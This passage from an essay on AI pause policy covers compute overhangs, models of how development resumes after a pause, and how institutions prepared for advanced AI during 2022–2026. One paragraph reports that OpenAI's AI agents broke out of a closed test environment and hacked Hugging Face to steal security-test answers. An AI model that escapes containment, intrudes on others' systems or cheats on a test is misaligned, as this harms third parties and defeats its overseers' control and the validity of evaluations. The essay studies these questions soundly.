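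Other cases looked similar but had different causes. Progress in fiber-optic cables stalled and then caught up with its trend, because one generation of cables needed three technical changes at once. Particle accelerators improved in bursts when physicists moved to new designs. These delays came from the difficulty of the technology, so they provide little evidence about the effects of lifting a ban. The United States did ban alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but there are no good figures for production costs before and after the ban. Consumption was lower afterwards, which does not suggest a sudden drop in price.

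Readers suggested warships as another example. A treaty signed in 1922 restricted the building of battleships, and after it lapsed in 1936 the United States built a huge fleet. The search's author found the tonnage data too unreliable to use. World War II was also an obvious alternative explanation for the fleet's growth.

AI Impacts gives several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that a government has stopped, and the workers are slow to return. Suppliers may also invest less in an input after losing an important customer. The article concludes that after a pause, AI progress would be more likely to resume at its old rate or a slower one than to catch up.

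This is moderate evidence against a large overhang. The search covered several hundred graphs, but probably only a few were of technologies that outside events had stopped while their inputs kept improving. If there were only three or four such cases, finding one partial overhang among them would not show that overhangs are rare.

An objection on the AI Impacts site is that AI differs from most of these technologies, whose progress depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause. AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which will get cheaper whether or not developers pause their most advanced work. The land speed record fits this objection well, because carmakers depended on jet engines, which armed forces and airlines were paying to improve. The same is true of AI chips to the extent that they have buyers other than the developers who pause. If governments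 capped only the largest training runs, companies that run existing models would still want better chips, but a broader pause on AI would remove many of those buyers.

### Is an overhang a reason not to pause?

Opponents of a pause combine the overhang argument with several others. They expect a pause to cover software but not chips, because chips have many other uses and research on them would be hard to restrict. They doubt that every important country would join, and expect work to move to those that stayed out. They also expect governments to lift the restrictions suddenly or haphazardly. Even if governments lifted them gradually, progress might be faster than it would have been without a pause, because more computing would be legally available each year. They also think safety research would stall without more capable models to study. They point out that before 2020 researchers had no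 general-purpose AI systems to experiment on, and argue that the theories of that period did little to help.

Supporters of a pause reply that the overhang matters less than the delay itself, which provides time to prepare if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived during the pause. They add that a later rush does harm only if it is shorter than the final stage of development would have been without a pause. Suppose that stage would have lasted two years. Researchers would lose most of their time with the most advanced systems if developers used up the overhang in three months, but none if it took two years or more. Supporters think such a fast rush is unlikely because new data centers, research and training runs partly depend on one another and can't all happen at once.

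They also object that hardly anyone proposes a pause that ends all at once. Most proposals treat a pause as a way to gain time for permanent regulation. That description is fair, but opponents can reply that a government may not carry out its original plan. AI Impacts lists several ways a limit on training could end suddenly. It might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it for fear of a foreign rival. On the fast-overhang curve, a sudden end would do the most damage about two years into the pause.

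Yudkowsky and Soares reject the whole argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their book. In the version they discuss, developers should advance AI as fast as possible so that the best systems always need a large share of the world's computing power, and no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of very fast AI systems. They answer that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was gradual but too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might still discover better algorithms and chip designs, and soon make thousands of faster successors possible. There is plenty of room for such improvements, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

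This is a good objection to racing, because it means racing might not keep progress smooth. But an overhang could still be dangerous. An AI that crossed a threshold after a long pause would have more spare hardware to use than if it had crossed the same threshold earlier, so the jump could be larger.

Their stronger objection is that smoother progress helps only if people use the intermediate systems to learn how to make the next ones safe. Because they think alignment is far from solved, they do not expect training more systems sooner to teach people this. People who share this view have little reason to fear losing experience with intermediate systems, unlike those who expect most safety progress to come from studying them. The disagreement about overhangs is therefore largely the same as the one about Bostrom's safety windfall.

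Yudkowsky and Soares add that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify OpenAI's speed, then set out to build far more computing hardware. His conduct does not refute the argument, but it suggests that someone worried about unused chips could slow chip production instead of speeding up AI development.

### Resuming at the old pace

An overhang causes a jump only if developers use it all at once. Gan shows how a company could avoid this in the takeoff scenario described in the previous section. He assumes that the company's computing doubles every six months, in line with the growth in computing used for training since the early 2010s. After a one-year pause, the company has four times as much. If it normally gives half of its computing to capability research, it can now follow its original schedule by using only an eighth. In his notation, where G is the growth rate of computing,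 K(u) the amount available at time u, x₀ the normal research share and τ the length of the pause,

x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀K(u).

In what Gan calls a replay, the company uses the same amount of computing at each stage as it would have without the pause, so it reaches every level of ability exactly τ months late. Limiting the share of computing used for capability research can reproduce the original pace exactly, so, contrary to one objection, a gradual end to a pause doesn't have to allow faster progress than before.

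If the company instead goes back to using half of its computing for capability research, it catches up. Research speed in this model grows with the square root of computing, so the company at first advances twice as fast as it would have at the same level of ability had it not waited. By the end, it is still advancing about 35 percent faster. Progress that would have taken 18 months takes about 11.

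The table compares these ways of resuming after a twelve-month pause at the start of the scenario. Gan gives the 15 percent figure and a result that implies the 70 percent figure. The other figures follow from his formulas, with the hazard set so that the risk without a pause is 75 percent in every case.

| How development resumes | Chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing | Chance if it works as Gan assumes |
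|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | 75% |
| At the original pace | 76% | 15% |
| Catching up, step hazard proportional to pace | 70% | 20% |
| Catching up, step hazard proportional to pace squared | 78% | 24% |

When safety research achieves nothing, catching up after a pause can make the company safer. The pause adds little danger because the first model is fairly weak, and afterwards the company spends less time running each of the more dangerous models. But if the step hazard rises steeply with pace, with an exponent above about 1.6, the pause makes catastrophe more likely.

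When safety research works, catching up is riskier than a replay even if the step hazard is only proportional to pace, because the company has almost seven fewer months to learn before it builds the final model. The pause still cuts the risk by more than 50 percentage points in every case. In this scenario, an overhang is a good reason to control how development resumes, but it is a reason to avoid the pause only if safety research is nearly useless.

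A replay also leaves most of the company's computing free for other work. If the company puts all its computing into safety research for a year, then uses an eighth of its computing to replay its development and keeps the rest on safety, the risk falls to 2 percent. But customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If the company instead returns safety research to its normal 5 percent of computing after the first year and gives customers most of the rest, the risk is 9 percent and customers lose 4.7 percent. An overhang can therefore help as well as harm, because the computing that built up during the pause makes both options possible.

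### How long could anyone control the pace?

The longer a pause lasts, the harder a replay becomes to enforce. If computing keeps doubling every six months, the share of it needed to repeat the original schedule is about 3 percent after two years and 0.05 percent after five. Regulators would then have to keep 99.95 percent of a company's computing out of capability research. A company that exceeded its limit by one percentage point would be using about twenty times the permitted amount.

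The same growth makes international agreements less stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At the start, the follower would need twelve months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader, partly because it can no longer copy new advances. After two years of growth in computing, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader therefore has less and less time to detect cheating and respond, and needs increasingly expensive monitoring to deter it. In the paper's example, the agreement can last about 19 months. It could last 25 months if both countries also did verified safety research, or 32 if monitoring were half as expensive.

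The AI Futures Project's scenario includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these limits. Gan's dates depend on assumed national interests and monitoring costs, so they are not forecasts. They also depend on computing power growing at its full rate throughout the pause. An agreement that slowed chip production would give each country more time to respond to cheating and leave less unused computing power when the pause ended.

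## Do institutions get ready with time, or only when they see what the technology can do?

Even if governments can control the pace of AI development for several years, they may not use the time to prepare. The danger of a transition depends partly on readiness, meaning how well institutions and society can prevent, absorb and correct harm from the technology. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare. The extra time would help if readiness grows with time, as officials train inspectors, negotiate treaties and pass laws. But people may do little of this until a system alarms them, in which case a pause while AI still looks harmless would add almost nothing to readiness.

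### When a pause adds readiness

A simple model shows how much the difference matters. Suppose AI would take five years to advance from its present level to superintelligence, and let V be the fraction of that distance that people have seen it cover. If society's readiness is R, the transition risk is 20% × e^(−R). People are willing to build a readiness of 3V, so after seeing systems just short of superintelligence they would want enough to cut the risk to 1 percent. But laws, budgets and training take time, so readiness closes the remaining gap at a rate of only a fifth a year:

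dR/dt = (3V − R)/5.

Without a pause, readiness reaches about 1.1 by the time of the transition, and the risk is 6.6 percent. The table compares this society with one that faces the same risk without a pause but gains a fixed amount of readiness each year, whatever its people have seen.

| Length of pause | Readiness grows with time | Readiness follows visible capability, pause after year 1 | Readiness follows visible capability, pause after year 4 |
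|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 2 years | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.2% |
| 10 years | 0.7% | 5.4% | 2.1% |

If readiness grows with time, the date of the pause makes no difference. But if readiness depends on the capability people can see, an early pause soon stops helping, because people prepare only as much as modest systems seem to require. In that case, the risk would stay above 5 percent however long the early pause lasted, and waiting two years after people have seen impressive systems would reduce the risk more than waiting ten years before.

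A pause helps in the second case only because institutions are slow. If they responded immediately, the risk would be 1 percent even without a pause. These rates are illustrative, and the model leaves out the danger that people may not survive the systems whose capabilities convince institutions to prepare. In Gan's takeoff scenario, such systems are already dangerous to run, so a late pause may not work.

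### Acting too early and acting too late

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies easy to correct instead of relying on forecasts. That is good advice for most technologies, but it helps little with a transition if nobody could correct its failure.

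*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In Collingridge's dilemma, a government that acts late knows what is wrong but can no longer fix it easily, whereas in the evidence dilemma the harm may arrive before the government knows enough to act.

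In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers sort risks into those to address now and those to defer until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. They reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. They expect to foresee the deferred risks in time if safety research speeds up along with AI. Deferring a risk is reasonable when the danger grows gradually, but it would fail if the danger appeared suddenly or required a law or treaty that took longer to put in place than the warning allowed.

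### How much warning does society get?

Society can also prepare for harmful uses of AI that it can't stop developers from enabling. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it spreads. In its example, criminals use AI to write deceptive emails to break into a company's computers. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train employees to recognize such emails, or plant false documents so that stolen files are less useful.

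Bernardi and colleagues expect adaptation to become more important as cheaper training makes restrictions on AI models harder to enforce. Adaptation can be proactive, or it can be reactive, coming after harm has occurred, which works only if society survives that harm. In Britain, for example, speed limits and road safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths, but only after drivers had killed many people.

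In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner calls the time available to prepare an adaptation buffer. It begins when the most advanced models, or clear forecasts about them, show what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and it ends when models with that ability are widely available. During the buffer, governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their computer security, or stockpile protective equipment for an epidemic. Toner notes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. If the buffer lasts two years and governments start work on a five-year law when it begins, the law will take effect three years after the models are widely available.

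Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of dangerous capabilities, and they can also recognize those capabilities sooner. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies responded to specialists' measurements, before anyone had used the capability to cause a disaster. Toner warns that the buffer may still be too short if several new threats arrive at once. She limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

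The time available for decisions could shrink further if AI speeds up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, while people and institutions would not speed up as much. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, think that the leading AI companies can already change global security faster than governments and international organizations can design rules.

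MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting early on problems that will arise before superintelligence can help, and on work with long delays, such as negotiating treaties, building institutions and training people who will make important decisions. They would leave some other work until later, including most work on nanotechnology. Looking for new drugs by hand today also achieves little if AI will soon transform drug discovery.

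Some opportunities for agreement also disappear as capabilities become visible. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share of power after superintelligence to a 20 percent chance of having all of it, so they could agree in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Even a demonstration that shows who is likely to win makes agreement harder. A society that waits to see what the technology can do before negotiating will therefore miss some of the best agreements, even if it later builds good defenses.

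### From ChatGPT to the first summits

The years since late 2022 offer a test of how readiness grows, although readiness is hard to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) outlines how to choose measurable indicators of the capacities that would help a society cope with a shock. A rougher method is to ask whether each event led to attention, promises or working safeguards.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Eleven months later, governments held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recounts that they agreed to support a shared scientific report on the risks. They met again in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Governments probably acted mainly because they had seen what the technology could do, since language models had existed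 for years without leading to a summit. Lobbying also helped, but it was partly a reaction to the same models. For example, a widely signed open letter in March 2023 asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month.

The summits brought mostly attention and promises, but also some working capacity. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which still tests new models. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary.

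In the United States, federal AI safety policy weakened while AI improved. Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025 by rescinding an order that had asked developers to run safety evaluations, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Weeks later his vice president told the Paris summit that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considered excessive (A&O Shearman's *White House issues Executive Order establishing a national policy framework*).

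Over roughly the same period, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour. The reversal followed a change of government, and greater capability did not prevent it. This is good evidence against a model in which readiness only rises as people see more of what the technology can do.

### The response to Mythos

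The administration changed course again in 2026. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

On June 2, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, Trump signed an order on AI oversight. He had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). The signed order set up a voluntary framework that could give the government up to 30 days of access to new models, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

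The government soon went beyond voluntary measures. On June 12 it applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and Anthropic suspended access to both for several weeks. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and officials approved a wider release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls these steps a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress.

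This is the clearest case of visible capability changing policy. An administration that had dismantled earlier safety measures was holding back new models within ten weeks of one company's announcement. The government's dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already declared a "supply chain risk", may explain part of this, but not all of it, because the government also restricted OpenAI's model.

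Officials used the controls to delay releases, but the controls were designed quickly and not well. The administration finished its framework for evaluating models in early August and did not publish it. Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill for civilian oversight, argued that oversight belongs in an agency where it "can be seen and questioned" (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The Center for American Progress points out that a president could use secret rules to favor one company or punish another.

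Even after an alarming demonstration, institutions cannot get trained staff within weeks. The Institute for Progress, a research group that studies innovation policy, thinks American policymakers are poorly equipped to measure and forecast the automation of AI research. It recommends at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also warns that if serious risks appear before anyone has prepared, public pressure could lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on data centers.

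### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

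The accident probably explains some of the support for the statement, but Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause on June 4, when it disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of its code. The companies' lobbying also mattered. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Capability, the accident and lobbying all increased support for the statement, so their effects are hard to separate.

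The statement brought attention and a request for tools, but no safeguard. The practical responses to the break-in came from the two companies involved. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's tests. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Hugging Face's defenses were in place before the break-in, which is evidence that ordinary preparation can help against a new kind of attacker.

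### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Local opposition to data centers was strong, and national elections were five weeks away. Public opinion therefore seems a more likely immediate cause than any single new capability, though that summer's incidents had given people more to worry about.

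The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

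In early December 2026 the accord was therefore still a promise, although a more specific one than in September. Auditors cannot check controls against a standard that does not exist yet, so the first useful results can hardly come before 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds the same difficulty in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules. The duties it lists include severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, which depend on other things that somebody must build first. A government that starts only after an alarming demonstration has to complete these steps in order.

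### When attackers and defenders both have AI

The PHP emergency of October 2026 tested working defenses. An estimated 70 percent of websites use PHP, a programming language. On October 21, its developers released urgent fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and other organizations temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

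Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The adaptation buffer lasted days at most. A new capability was the immediate cause of the emergency, since AI had helped to find the flaws, and the leak made it urgent.

Defenders could respond that quickly because much of the system they needed already existed, including software developers' long-established ways to report flaws, write fixes and distribute them. This supports the view that readiness can accumulate over time, though much of it came from earlier attacks rather than foresight. One emergency without reported mass exploitation doesn't show that the defenses would hold again, and nobody has an equally practiced routine for responding to an AI system that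 escapes control.

### The international appeals

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

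Neither the Paris Call, which is a promise, nor Guterres's appeal, which is a request for one, had produced a working safeguard by early December. Diplomatic lobbying seems to have driven both while AI was improving rapidly. Even if countries meet Guterres's deadline, they will have a framework almost exactly five years after ChatGPT's release, and they would still have to put it into practice.

### Rules written before the harm

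Europe provides the best evidence that governments can start before a technology alarms them. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, more than five years after the proposal, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report by Bengio and colleagues. If the Commission had waited for ChatGPT and then moved at the same speed, enforcement would have begun in early 2028.

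The act also shows the limits of early rules. The original proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and missed an important part of the problem. Negotiators wrote many of the duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models in 2023, after they had seen ChatGPT. Starting early was still useful, because they could add those duties to a law that was already in progress.

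Neither time alone nor seeing what the technology can do fully explains when institutions get ready. Attention followed impressive or frightening events within weeks, promises took months, and rules with legal force took years. Most of the responses that worked quickly relied on skills and procedures that people already had. A pause before such events could still be valuable if governments used it for slow work, such as training inspectors and drafting laws they could later adjust. The reversal of 2025 suggests that they may not do this without public pressure.

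### Showing people what the systems can do

If institutions prepare in response to the capabilities they see, their readiness depends partly on whether companies show people their most advanced systems. A company that uses its best models only for its own research can advance quickly while everyone else judges AI by older products. The Institute for Progress warns that automated research could widen this gap between internal and public systems and give a few companies a large advantage in power. In the model at the start of this section, if people see each advance a year late, they have less time to respond and the transition risk rises from 6.6 to 9.5 percent.

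The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule that could reverse the gap. Companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. They would probably release many models to the public during those months, so people would see what those models could do before companies used them to build newer ones. The rule would also slow automated research most where it would otherwise go fastest. Auditors would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some practice.

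Releasing a dangerous capability to the public shortens Toner's adaptation buffer by giving others less time to prepare, and a model that can break into computers helps attackers as much as defenders. But people can take a system seriously without a public release. Mythos changed American policy while the public had no access to it, because Anthropic described specific results that officials found credible. Demonstrating systems to governments and giving selected defenders access could therefore provide much of the benefit with less danger, although the company and a few officials would then decide what everyone else learns.

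Institutions can also prepare for a crisis by practicing. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether companies should already slow down aggressively, but all of them favor trying a moderate slowdown now so that governments and auditors learn how to manage a larger one. They suggest starting with a rule that companies use 5 to 20 percent of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. Such a trial would use current public interest to build skills that take years to develop, and officials would still have those skills if that interest faded again.
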